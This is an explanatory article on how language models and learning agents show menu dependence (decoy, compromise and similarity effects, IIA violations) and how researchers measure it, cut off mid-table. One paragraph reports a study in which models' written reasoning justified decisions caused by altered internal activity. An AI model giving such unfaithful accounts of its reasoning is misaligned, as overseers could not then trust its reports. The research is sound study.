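# How trained AI agents choose from a set of options, and whether the options they pass up affect the choice

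## What it means for a choice to depend on the other options

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, and a foregone alternative is an available option that the agent did not choose. Menu dependence occurs when the preference between two options changes because other options are added to or removed from the menu. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it in people for more than fifty years. Researchers now also look for it in AI agents, mainly language models and agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward.

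Suppose an AI shopping agent has to buy a microwave oven. Offered a small Emerson and a mid-sized Panasonic, it buys the Emerson. When a larger Panasonic with a worse discount is added, it buys the mid-sized Panasonic instead. An agent that gave each oven a fixed value and chose the highest could not do this. It might switch to the larger Panasonic or stay with the Emerson, but the added option would not change how it ranked the other two.

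The ovens come from an experiment in which Simonson and Tversky (1992, *Choice in Context*) offered 60 people the first two ovens and another 60 all three. In the first group, 57% took the Emerson and 43% the mid-sized Panasonic. In the second, 27% took the Emerson, 60% the mid-sized Panasonic and 13% the third oven. Everyone had looked through the whole range beforehand, so both groups already knew the third oven existed. Because each person chose only once, the experiment shows that the favourite differed between the groups but doesn't show any individual switching. In other settings, a new option can give information about the old ones, and switching may then be sensible.

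### Choice probabilities, IIA and regularity

Most agents choose with some randomness, so the precise definitions use probabilities. The choice probability P(A | S) is the chance that the agent picks A from menu S. Researchers usually estimate it for people from the share of a group that picks A. They can often compute it directly for a language model, which gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

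Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T)

for any two menus S and T that contain both A and B. If an agent prefers A to B by two to one when it sees only those two, it must still prefer A by two to one when ten other options sit beside them. When every probability is above zero, this amounts to giving each option one fixed positive strength and choosing it in proportion to that strength. To capture departures from IIA, Seshadri and colleagues add a term for each pair of options, which measures how far the presence of one raises or lowers the appeal of the other.

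Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires only that adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen, so P(A | S) must be at least as large as P(A | T) whenever T is S with something added. IIA implies regularity. If a new option takes a fifth of the choices and the odds among the old options stay the same, as IIA requires, each old option keeps four fifths of its former share, so none can gain. Regularity does not imply IIA, as a well-known example about transport shows.

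Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, describe a traveller who flips a coin to choose between bus and taxi and does not care about the colour of the bus. With a blue bus and a taxi on offer, the traveller picks each 50% of the time. When a red bus is added, the taxi keeps its 50% and the two buses split the rest. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), each of the three would get a third, so the taxi would lose share to a bus that differs from the first only in colour.

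| What joins the menu | Shares before | Shares after | Odds between the original two | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red bus (constructed example) | blue bus 50, taxi 50 | blue bus 25, taxi 50, red bus 25 | from 1:1 to 1:2 | fails | holds |
| A larger Panasonic (experiment) | Emerson 57, mid-sized Panasonic 43 | Emerson 27, mid-sized Panasonic 60, larger Panasonic 13 | from 1.3:1 to 0.45:1 | fails | fails |

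The failure of regularity in the oven data only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, on a one-sided test. If it is real, it is more informative than the failure of IIA. Yang and Brandenburger show that the traveller's behaviour can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of fixed rankings in which the red bus comes top a quarter of the time, the blue bus a quarter of the time, and the taxi half the time. So a failure of IIA may mean only that someone has pooled several choosers, or several moods of one chooser, each with stable preferences. Such pooling cannot explain a failure of regularity, because an option that comes top of a fixed ranking on a long menu also comes top on any shorter menu that still includes it. The distinction matters for AI experiments because they routinely pool answers across many prompts.

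Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found a pattern much like the bus example in Jev, a commercial AI model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They started with the right answer and the strongest wrong answer, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. On questions where both original answers had some support, the right answer's average probability barely moved, from 0.656 to 0.640. The original wrong answer fell from about 0.34 to about 0.24, with most of the difference going to the paraphrase. On those averages, the odds in favour of the right answer rose from roughly 1.9:1 to 2.7:1, which violates IIA even though neither original answer gained probability.

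The same experiment shows that a change of top choice is weaker evidence than it sounds. On one set of banking questions, adding the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5–6% for other added options. Some of those changes are noise, since identical calls to Jev typically return slightly different numbers. Others can happen without violating regularity. For example, if an option at 55% loses half its support to a near-copy, it falls behind a rival that stays at 45%. But if a deterministic agent always takes A from {A, B} and always takes B from {A, B, C}, B goes from 0% to 100%, which violates both conditions.

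### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Researchers have named three ways in which a third option tends to shift a choice between two others. All three are easiest to see when the options differ in two attributes, such as price and quality. For example, wine A is rated 4.2 out of 5 and costs £12, and wine B is rated 3.7 and costs £7, so neither is better on both attributes.

A third wine with a rating of 4.0 at £14 would be worse than A in both respects but better rated than B. A is then the target, B the competitor and the third wine the decoy, and the attraction effect is a rise in the target's share when the decoy is added. If the third wine instead has a rating of 4.6 and costs £20, it is a reasonable purchase in its own right and makes A the middle option. A rise in A's share is then the compromise effect. If the third wine has a rating of 4.1 and costs £11, it is a close substitute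 for A. The similarity effect is a fall in A's share that is proportionally larger than the fall in B's, and the buses and the taxi are an extreme case of it.

"Share" can mean two things here, and Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues (2023), in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, criticize the literature for often failing to distinguish them. In the weak version of an effect, an option gains relative to its rival, while in the strong version its own probability rises. A weak attraction or compromise effect violates IIA, and a strong one also violates regularity. The effects can also act in opposite directions. A wine rated 4.1 at £12.10 is both a decoy for A and a close substitute for it, so the attraction effect predicts a gain for A and the similarity effect predicts a loss. A finding of "a context effect" is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter specifies which effect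 and which version.

The evidence for the weak versions in people is good. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three effects reliably changed relative shares, but attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the attraction effect on 2,293 people under 24 ways of displaying the options. The effect appeared in 23 of them, and in many of those people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor. That measure compares the target with the competitor within three-option menus, so it tests the weak version, not regularity.

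The attraction effect also depends on what the options look like. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) reports that it held for visual attributes that people can perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, and reversed for attributes such as colour. The effect is smaller outside the laboratory. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain and found a shift of roughly 1%, which was much weaker among frequent wine buyers. They had to infer each menu from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day, which may have made the estimate less precise. The human benchmark for an AI agent therefore depends on the options and the setting. A model that shows a large attraction effect when prices and ratings are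 set out in a table may resemble people in a laboratory but still be far more susceptible than people in a shop.

### Two meanings of regret

Research on learning agents uses the word "regret" in two different senses. In the sense used here, a choice is regret-sensitive when the chooser weighs how an outcome compares with what a rejected option would have given. Regret theory expresses such comparisons as a formula. Suppose that, on a coin toss, bet A pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while bet B pays £11 on one side and nothing on the other. An agent that values each bet separately ignores which side B pays on, since the chances and amounts are the same either way. The side matters to a regret-sensitive agent because choosing A leaves it at most £1 behind if B also pays on heads, but £11 behind half the time if B pays on tails.

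Performance regret is how much less reward an agent earns than it would have earned by always choosing the best option. Suppose one lever pays £1 on 60% of pulls and another pays £1 on 50%. An agent that pulls 100 times and spends 30 of those pulls on the worse lever has an expected performance regret of 30 × £0.10, or £3. The researcher calculates this from the outside, and the agent need not represent the foregone lever at all. An agent can have almost no performance regret without ever comparing an outcome with what it might have had, and weighing every foregone outcome doesn't guarantee low regret. A paper that calls an algorithm "low-regret" is therefore describing its performance, not its motives.

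Regret-sensitive choice can cause menu dependence, because each new option adds a comparison. The traveller with the two buses shows that menu dependence can have other causes too. Regret sensitivity can also be hard to detect from choices alone. Davis-Stober and colleagues simulated a model of choosers who try to minimise regret, and found that a mixture of fixed rankings could have produced the same choice probabilities for some sets of options but not others. So a test of menu dependence is not enough to determine whether an agent is regret-sensitive. That requires an experiment that varies the reward the agent would have received from the option it passed up.

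### How the agents learn to choose

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of which records how people describe, justify and regret their choices. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Some methods use these judgements to train a separate reward model that scores answers. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry formula, which relates the difference between two answers' scores to the chance that one is judged better. Other methods train the language model directly on the judgements. Reward training uses a numerical score from an environment or an automatic checker, for instance one based on whether a program passes its tests. Developers vary the order and mix of these stages.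 Conversational models are trained mainly to follow instructions and converse, while reasoning models are trained to work through problems at length before answering.

A reinforcement learning agent in the older sense usually starts without any training on human writing. It acts in a game, a simulation or a simple task with a few levers, receives rewards, and adjusts either its estimate of what each action is worth or its tendency to take that action. Reward training applies the same family of methods to language models, but these have already been trained on human writing. If a language model shows an attraction effect, it may have learned it from that writing. An agent trained only with levers and rewards cannot have done so, and any menu dependence in its choices must come from its design, its task or the way it learns.

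### Three places where foregone alternatives can act

Most obviously, an extra option can affect a choice when it is on the agent's current menu, as with the decoy wine and the larger Panasonic. The agent sees the extra option while it chooses, so removing that option should remove the effect.

Foregone alternatives can also affect a choice earlier, while an agent is learning what each option is worth. Simonson and Tversky found a similar effect in people, whom they asked to choose between personal computers priced at $2 per kilobyte of memory. Of those who had first chosen among computers where memory cost $4 per kilobyte, 52% picked the machine with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had first seen memory at 50 cents. The final menus were identical, so the difference came from the options people had seen earlier. Past options can influence a learning agent in a similar way. If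 it stores five points as a good result because it saw them beside one point, or as a poor result because it saw them beside nine, it is using relative value encoding. The stored value can then mislead it when the five-point option appears alongside different options. Tasks with full feedback, which show the outcomes of both chosen and unchosen options, give the agent the most outcomes to compare.

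The remaining place is the set of comparisons that developers use in preference training. A human or AI judge sees two answers and picks one, and training then pushes the model towards the winner and away from the loser. The judge makes the choice here, and the losing answer is not present when the model later talks to a user. Seshadri and colleagues note that many applications of preference learning assume choices come from a stable utility, meaning a fixed value for each item. If the judges' choices are menu-dependent, an answer's score may depend partly on which answers it was compared with.

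Different experiments isolate these influences. Researchers can test the effect of the available options by keeping a trained model fixed and changing its menu. They can test the effect of an agent's history by varying the outcomes it saw during learning and keeping the final menu the same. To test the effect of the training comparisons, they have to train two copies of a model on different comparisons and then give both the same choices. Language models complicate this a little because a prompt can contain a long record of past choices and their outcomes, and the model can learn values from that record without any change to its weights.

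## How menu dependence is measured in a language model

A test of menu dependence needs at least two prompts that are identical except that one lists two options and the other adds a third. The tester records how the model divides its choices between the original two options in each prompt and compares the results. It is hard to be sure that the third option caused any difference, because models also react to the order of a list, its labels and small changes of wording.

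### A test from start to finish

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested whether adding a weaker job applicant changes which of two stronger applicants a model hires. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In one version, they told the model to act as a recruiter, hire one nurse, and treat clinical decision-making and patient care as equally important. One of the stronger applicants, the target, had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care. The other, the competitor, had the reverse, so that neither would be clearly better.

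Valkanova and Yordanov then added a decoy with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, which was worse than the target in both respects but had more patient care experience than the competitor. The model had to answer with a single letter. To test the strong version of the attraction effect, they subtracted the probability of choosing the target without the decoy from the probability of choosing it with the decoy. The same answers can also be used to test IIA, by comparing the odds of choosing the target over the competitor with and without the decoy.

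Testers get these probabilities in different ways depending on the model. GPT-3.5 returned probabilities for the 100 most likely next tokens. Valkanova and Yordanov added up the probabilities for the variants of each letter (such as "A" and a lower-case "a" after a space), rescaled the totals to sum to one, and averaged them over the possible orders of the candidates. GPT-4 returned no probabilities, so they sampled 100 answers for each of six orders and counted how often each candidate was chosen.

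The two original options should be closely matched because a share near 100% has little room to rise. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two equivalent products, one of them with a seller's sentence such as "Only a few left in stock", and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the sentence at least 95% of the time under six conditions, but the price premium needed to cancel that advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A strong decoy and a weak one may likewise look the same if the target already has 95% of the choices.

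### What softmax guarantees, and what it doesn't

The formula that turns logits into probabilities is called softmax:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token the model could produce, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random as it rises. Dividing the probability of a by that of b cancels the sum and leaves

P(a) / P(b) = exp((uₐ − u_b) / τ)

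If a has a logit of 3 and b a logit of 2, the odds of a over b at a temperature of 1 are about 2.7 to 1, whatever the logit of c. If the tester rules out c and rescales the remaining probabilities, those odds stay the same. So within a single prompt, IIA follows from the arithmetic. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that this way of turning logits into choice probabilities is identical to a standard economic model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the chooser picks the option with the highest total.

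This guarantee does not extend to a second prompt that lists c. The model processes the whole menu before it computes any logit, so the text about c can change the logits of a and b. If adding c raises the logit of a from 3 to 3.5 and leaves that of b at 2, the odds of a over b rise from 2.7:1 to 4.5:1. This change violates IIA, even though softmax satisfies it within each prompt.

Rajput and colleagues compared systems that read the options together with systems that read each one separately. They measured shifts in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), where a shift of 0.7 roughly doubles or halves the odds. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores, and adding one option typically moved its log odds by only 0.01–0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base saw all the options in one prompt, and its log odds moved by 0.70–1.10. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each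 option made its scores almost independent of the menu, but it then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. This suggests that reading the options together helps the model answer correctly but also makes its scores depend on the menu.

### The Buchanan and Foster index

Buchanan and Foster turned the change in odds into a score between 0 and 1. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, with a lower return and more risk. For each pair, D is the log odds of a over b on the two-option menu minus the log odds on the three-option menu, and the index is

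I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

If the odds don't change, D is 0 and I is 1. The bigger the change, the closer I gets to 0. Given I, the odds have changed by a factor of 2/I − 1, so I = 0.5 means a threefold change.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the scale with a survey question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without the option "not at all important", which had very little probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a factor of 2.4, so I would be about 0.59.

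The same score can correspond to very different changes in behaviour. The table shows how a's share of choices between a and b changes when the odds move against a.

| Index I | Factor by which the odds change | a's share, starting from 50% | a's share, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 45% | 98.8% |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 35% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 97.1% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 5% | 83.9% |

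A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that one choice in four has changed, or one in fifty. This may be why Valkanova and Yordanov, who measured shares, found that decoys inferior to both candidates made little difference, while Buchanan and Foster found substantial violations of IIA with the same kind of added option. The index also ignores direction, so a decoy that helps a can get the same score as one that helps b.

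Published scores are averages over many menus, so converting one into a change in odds is only illustrative. If half the menus show no change in odds and the other half show a nineteenfold change, the average index is 0.55, which converts to a 2.6-fold change even though no menu shows a change of that size.

### Why a decisive model can score badly

Buchanan and Foster assume that a model's logits reflect an underlying value for each portfolio, multiplied by a number they call κ (kappa). This number measures decisiveness, or how strongly the model's choice responds to a given difference in value. They estimate it by checking how much the gap between two logits grows as one portfolio's return or risk improves. It follows that

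D = (κ / τ) × the change in the value gap between a and b

In a decisive model, a small change in value produces a large change in odds. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. If a model scores 0.5 at a temperature of 1, the same logits give a score of 0.73 at a temperature of 2, although the model's preferences have not changed. Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1, but decisiveness still varied almost fortyfold between models.

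The lowest and highest scorers show how much decisiveness affects the score. Gemma 4 (31B), from Google, scored 0.12 with a κ of 1.48, and Llama 3.1 (8B), from Meta, scored 0.92 with a κ of 0.039. If each average is treated as a single menu, the odds changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. Dividing the log of each change by κ gives a shift worth about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. By these rough figures, the model with the worse score had the more stable values. But decisiveness does not explain every difference in score. Gemma 2 (9B) was slightly less decisive than Qwen 3 (8B) and still scored only about half as well.

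A training experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports the same conclusion. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same attitude to risk, with target values for κ of 1, 2 and 4. The index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. If the underlying change in value had stayed the same, the formula would give about 0.80 for the most decisive copy. So decisiveness explains part of the fall, and the values themselves probably also became more dependent on the menu.

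One way around the problem is to measure a decoy's effect in money, by finding how much the target's price can rise before the decoy no longer gives it an advantage. Buecheler and colleagues did this for sales sentences rather than decoys. Their results show that an influence can seem very strong just because the model barely responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and with some sales sentences it kept choosing the product at more than double the price. A money measure is therefore hard to interpret without a separate test of how strongly the model responds to price.

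### Separating the menu from its presentation

Position bias is the most serious complication. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) picked the letter shown first about 95% of the time, whatever it stood for. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) left several smaller models out of its analysis of hotel choices, partly because they kept choosing the first room. If a tester puts a decoy at the top of the list, the target moves down a place and may be chosen less often for that reason alone.

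Testing two options in both orders lets researchers remove a constant position bias. Suppose the log odds of choosing the first-listed option over the second are 3, and become −1 when the options swap places. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference, 2, as the effect of content. The remaining 1 is the advantage of being listed first. With three options, reversing the list is not enough because the middle option stays in the middle. All six orders are needed for each option to appear equally often in each position and equally often ahead of each other option. The size of the menu effect can also depend on order. In Rajput and colleagues' test, an added option similar to the wrong answer moved the log odds by 0.18 when it came first and 0.10 when it came last.

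Balancing can also make a model that ignores the options look consistent. If the order is balanced, a model that always takes the first option will choose each of two options half the time, and each of three a third of the time. The odds between the original two stay at 1:1, so the model gets a perfect IIA score. The tester therefore needs some pairs in which one option is plainly better. Buchanan and Foster found that position decided none of 1,260 comparisons between portfolios when one was plainly better. It decided 14% when higher returns came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Closely matched pairs are the most sensitive to position as well as to decoys.

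*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) also found, in 41 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, that answers changed with order mostly where the model's two leading options were close in probability. It shows that a common measure of position bias is the product of how many answers change with the order and how strongly those answers favour particular letters. Correcting for a model's preferred letters mainly reduces the second factor. Combining each order with its reverse mainly reduces the first, partly by making the model settle on the same wrong answer. A low bias score therefore doesn't guarantee that order has stopped affecting the choice, or that the remaining answers are sound.

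Labels need a similar check because the option labelled A is usually also listed first. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly selected labels and found no meaningful difference. Rajput and colleagues replaced descriptive option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the description elsewhere. The menu effect remained at least as large.

An index built on |D| always counts chance variation as menu dependence, a problem that repeated sampling addresses. Suppose a model prefers a to b nine times in ten whatever else is on offer, and the tester estimates this from 50 answers to each menu. Chance alone will lower the average index to about 0.75. Buchanan and Foster could read exact logits from models with public weights, but they had to sample the Claude and GPT models, with 50 queries for each three-option menu. Chance probably lowered those scores. Rajput and colleagues removed this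 bias by running every menu twice. They squared the shift in log odds and subtracted the amount that differences between identical runs would produce on their own. In simulated data with no real shift, the corrected figure averaged zero.

The test items should be new, because pretraining text may include famous decoy experiments and their results. A model that recognises one might repeat the human answer or avoid the known mistake. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used newly written attraction and compromise items for this reason. Varying the wording also helps, since rephrasing the instructions raised one model's index in Buchanan and Foster's test from 0.32 to 0.48.

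Finally, adding any third option makes the prompt longer and changes "two options" to "three", which can itself shift the odds. Rajput and colleagues found that even an unrelated news topic, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, moved Jev's log odds by about 0.2. Testers can estimate this general disturbance by adding a decoy inferior to both options, and only a larger shift is evidence of an attraction effect. Buchanan and Foster added only options of this kind, so their index measures how easily any extra option disturbs the odds, not how strongly a decoy attracts choices to a target. Testers can also check for an attraction effect by aiming the decoy at the competitor, which should reverse the effect, as it generally did in Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment.

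### Single tokens, reasoning and actions

One-token answers give the most exact measurements, but the first token may not match what the model would write in a longer answer. In tests on earlier instruction-trained models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers and showed more bias towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust than first-token probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's more recent test, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted labels, which is hidden when the label probabilities are rescaled to total 100%.

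When a model reasons before it answers, a single set of logits doesn't give the probability of each choice, because the reasoning may already have made one answer nearly certain, and another run might have led to the other. The tester has to sample many complete responses and count the final choices. Reasoning can also change what the controls are meant to hold steady. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves first, all four became more decisive, and position bias grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that extended reasoning made eight models' choices follow their beliefs more closely but only partly reduced their choice biases. A reasoning model could therefore get a worse IIA score just because it is more decisive.

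A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what influenced its choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new decision. A decoy may therefore affect a model's choice even if the reasoning never mentions it, so the tester still has to compare menus with and without the decoy.

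In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed models a simulated shop page with eight products, asked them to explain their reasoning, and recorded which product they added to the cart. Eight products can appear in 40,320 orders, so the researchers shuffled the positions at random instead of testing every order. They also varied prices, ratings and promotional tags. All three models in their main analysis favoured the top row but preferred different columns, and strong position effects remained when the models received a plain list of data instead of a picture. Testers can't assume that first place is always an advantage, because in the three-product menus of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first lowered a product's chances of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models.

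Allouah and colleagues analysed the purchases with a conditional logit, which gives each product a value based on its own features and position. The formula has the same form as softmax, so the fitted model always satisfies IIA. It can show how price or position affects sales, but not whether one product changes the appeal of another. To test this, researchers have to add and remove products deliberately or include terms for pairs of products, as Seshadri and colleagues do.

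A simulated purchase has no consequences for the model that makes it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made choices binding by requiring 20 models to carry out whichever of two tasks they picked. Adding a third task to this setup could test menu dependence. The results might differ from those of a one-token questionnaire, because the preferences models state or reveal in tests do not always predict what they do later, according to evidence cited in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

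## What language models do when an inferior option is added

Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment gives the clearest evidence that a decoy can steer a language model towards a particular option. They ran it for six jobs: nurse, welder, house cleaner, full-stack developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the target candidate for all six. It did the same to GPT-4 for every job except mechanical engineer, and the average increase in that likelihood was larger for GPT-4.

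Valkanova and Yordanov plot these rises without stating their exact size, but their significance test gives a rough minimum for GPT-4. With 600 answers in each condition, a target that starts near 50% has to change its share by about seven percentage points for the change to be significant at the 1% level. The change was significant at that level for five of the six jobs.

The target's own probability rose, so this is the strong version of the attraction effect, which violates regularity as well as IIA. People show the strong version less reliably, according to Cai and Pleskac's review, but the finding here covers only two models and six versions of one prompt, a much narrower sample than the review's.

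The results also varied widely with the order of the candidates, which the averages don't show. For a given order, GPT-4 often chose the same candidate almost every time, even though the target and competitor were meant to be evenly matched. In one version of the nurse task, the decoy came first, the competitor second and the target last. GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy present. But adding the decoy also moved the target from second place to third, so position may explain some of the change.

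### Where the added candidate sits

Whether a decoy affected GPT-4's choice of mechanical engineer depended on the decoy's qualifications. The target had a PhD and three years' experience of computer-aided design, while the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years. The original decoy, with a master's degree and two years, made no significant difference to GPT-4's choices. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy a PhD as well, GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often.

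They then tried every available combination of qualifications for the added candidate. When both qualifications were years of experience, the attraction effect was strongest for decoys that were worse than the target on both. When one qualification was a degree, the effect was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the target. A likely reason is that a shared degree makes the comparison easy, since the two candidates differ only in years of experience and the target has more.

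Some of the added candidates were not inferior to either of the original two. For example, the target had three years in one skill and six in the other, the competitor had six and three, and one added candidate had one and eight, which put the target in the middle. Adding this candidate made GPT-4 more likely to choose the target, a pattern called the compromise effect. GPT-3.5 showed a much weaker effect. A general preference for balanced candidates can't easily explain GPT-4's shift, because the competitor was as balanced as the target.

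When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the models were much less likely to choose the target. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that the added candidate had become the compromise. This is weaker evidence of menu dependence, because a model with fixed values might simply have ranked the added candidate above the target.

Some tests used "phantom" decoys, candidates who were better qualified than the target but could not take the job because they had no work permit. Adding an unavailable option like this tends to make people more likely to choose the target. It often had the same effect on the models, though less consistently than an ordinary decoy.

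*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) also found that several GPT models consistently showed human-like attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The models also showed a repulsion effect, in which a decoy helps the competitor instead of the target. The pattern of effects across different added options was not identical to the human one.

Attraction and repulsion are opposites, so a model can show both only with different options or different prompts. Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, reasoning that most users want advice rather than a decision. The advice also depended on the context, so a person who makes the final choice may still be exposed to the effect.

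### Pronouns and warnings

The pronouns used for job candidates can change how well a decoy works. The main hiring prompts used "their" for every candidate's experience. In a further test, Valkanova and Yordanov used "his" and "her", always gave the target and the competitor opposite genders, and varied the decoy's gender.

In GPT-3.5, the decoy helped both male and female targets significantly more when it had the same gender as the target. Adding a decoy of either gender almost always helped a male target. But in two of the six jobs, adding a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose a female target, even though she was better qualified than the decoy on both counts. The stronger effect for same-gender pairs fits the pattern with degrees, because a shared pronoun gives the target and decoy one more thing in common.

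GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average. The decoy's gender made no difference in three jobs but mattered in the other three. In those, which decoy worked better seemed to depend partly on whether men or women usually do the job. With only three jobs in each group, that split could easily be due to chance.

Telling the models about the bias did not reliably remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov wrote a long warning that defined the attraction effect and included a worked example. In it, they told the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore anyone whom another candidate beat on every relevant qualification. Neither model's bias changed significantly when averaged over the six jobs. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for other jobs.

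This was a weak test of the warning, because with six jobs and a 1% threshold, only a very consistent change would have counted as significant. The result is good evidence that the warning doesn't reliably fix the problem, but it doesn't rule out that the warning helps in some cases. Valkanova and Yordanov also tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role, which varied in length, flattery and instructions about fairness, but these made no significant difference either.

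Decoys could appear in real hiring by accident, for example when a database holds an applicant's current CV and an older, thinner one. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could also purposely submit a fake CV that is weaker than their real one.

### Close substitutes and long lists

A decoy requires options that differ on at least two attributes, and many menus given to AI systems aren't structured this way. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev to sort short texts, such as questions from bank customers, into named categories. An added category could resemble the right answer or the strongest wrong answer, but it wasn't a worse version of either, as a decoy would be.

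An October 2026 study set out two competing predictions before data collection. Adding a category that resembled the wrong answer would shift the odds towards the wrong answer if there was an attraction effect, or towards the right answer if there was a similarity effect. The odds moved towards the right answer by about 10%, which is the direction one would expect in people when the new option is a close substitute.

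Rajput and colleagues found no detectable effect from adding a category resembling the right answer, although it should then have made the right answer less likely. This may be because Jev moved slightly towards the right answer whatever they added. An unrelated topic raised the log odds of the right answer by about 0.05, and a random category from the same set raised them by about 0.03. Relative to those increases, the category resembling the right answer lowered the log odds a little. This explanation is tentative because the differences are only a few hundredths.

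A large menu effect need not have a consistent direction. When Rajput and colleagues added an option, Qwen3.5-4B-Base shifted far more than Jev, but most of the movement cancelled out across questions. On average, its log odds moved towards the right answer by only 0.18 when the extra option resembled the wrong answer, and by 0.02 when it was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The model was mostly unstable, although the size of the shifts alone could be mistaken for a strong human-like bias.

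The instability grows with the number of options. Rajput and colleagues put the right answer and the strongest wrong answer at the top of a list and filled the rest with other categories. When those categories came from unrelated subjects, Jev's log odds typically differed from their two-option value by 0.26 with four options in all, 0.68 with 32, and 1.02 with 255. The last is almost a threefold change in the odds. Categories from the same subject had a smaller effect, with a shift of 0.80 at 255 options.

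The unrelated filler also lowered Jev's accuracy, and by more than the related filler did. At 255 options, the unrelated filler received only 6.8% of the probability but lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. The related filler lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points at 255 options and did not lower it at 64.

### An option worse than everything else

Buchanan and Foster tested a wider range of models than the hiring study did. All were publicly available in June 2026 and answered without extended reasoning. The added portfolio was worse than both of the others, so the experiment tests whether a model ignores an option it has no reason to choose, not whether it shows an attraction effect.

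All twelve models did well on simpler tests of consistency. Every model satisfied monotonicity, meaning that when one of two portfolios had a higher return and less risk, the model always gave it the higher probability. The models were also nearly always transitive, meaning that if they preferred a to b and b to c, they preferred a to c. Claude 4.5 Haiku was transitive in 85.7% of cases, and the other eleven models in at least 95.7%.

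Every model's odds changed when the worthless portfolio was added. The table below lists the models from the lowest IIA index to the highest. The change in value is the natural logarithm of the change in odds, divided by decisiveness (κ). Both conversions are rough.

| Model | IIA index | Change in odds | Decisiveness (κ) | Change in value (points of return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15-fold | 1.482 | 1.8 |
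| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6-fold | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2-fold | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1-fold | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0-fold | 0.393 | 2.8 |
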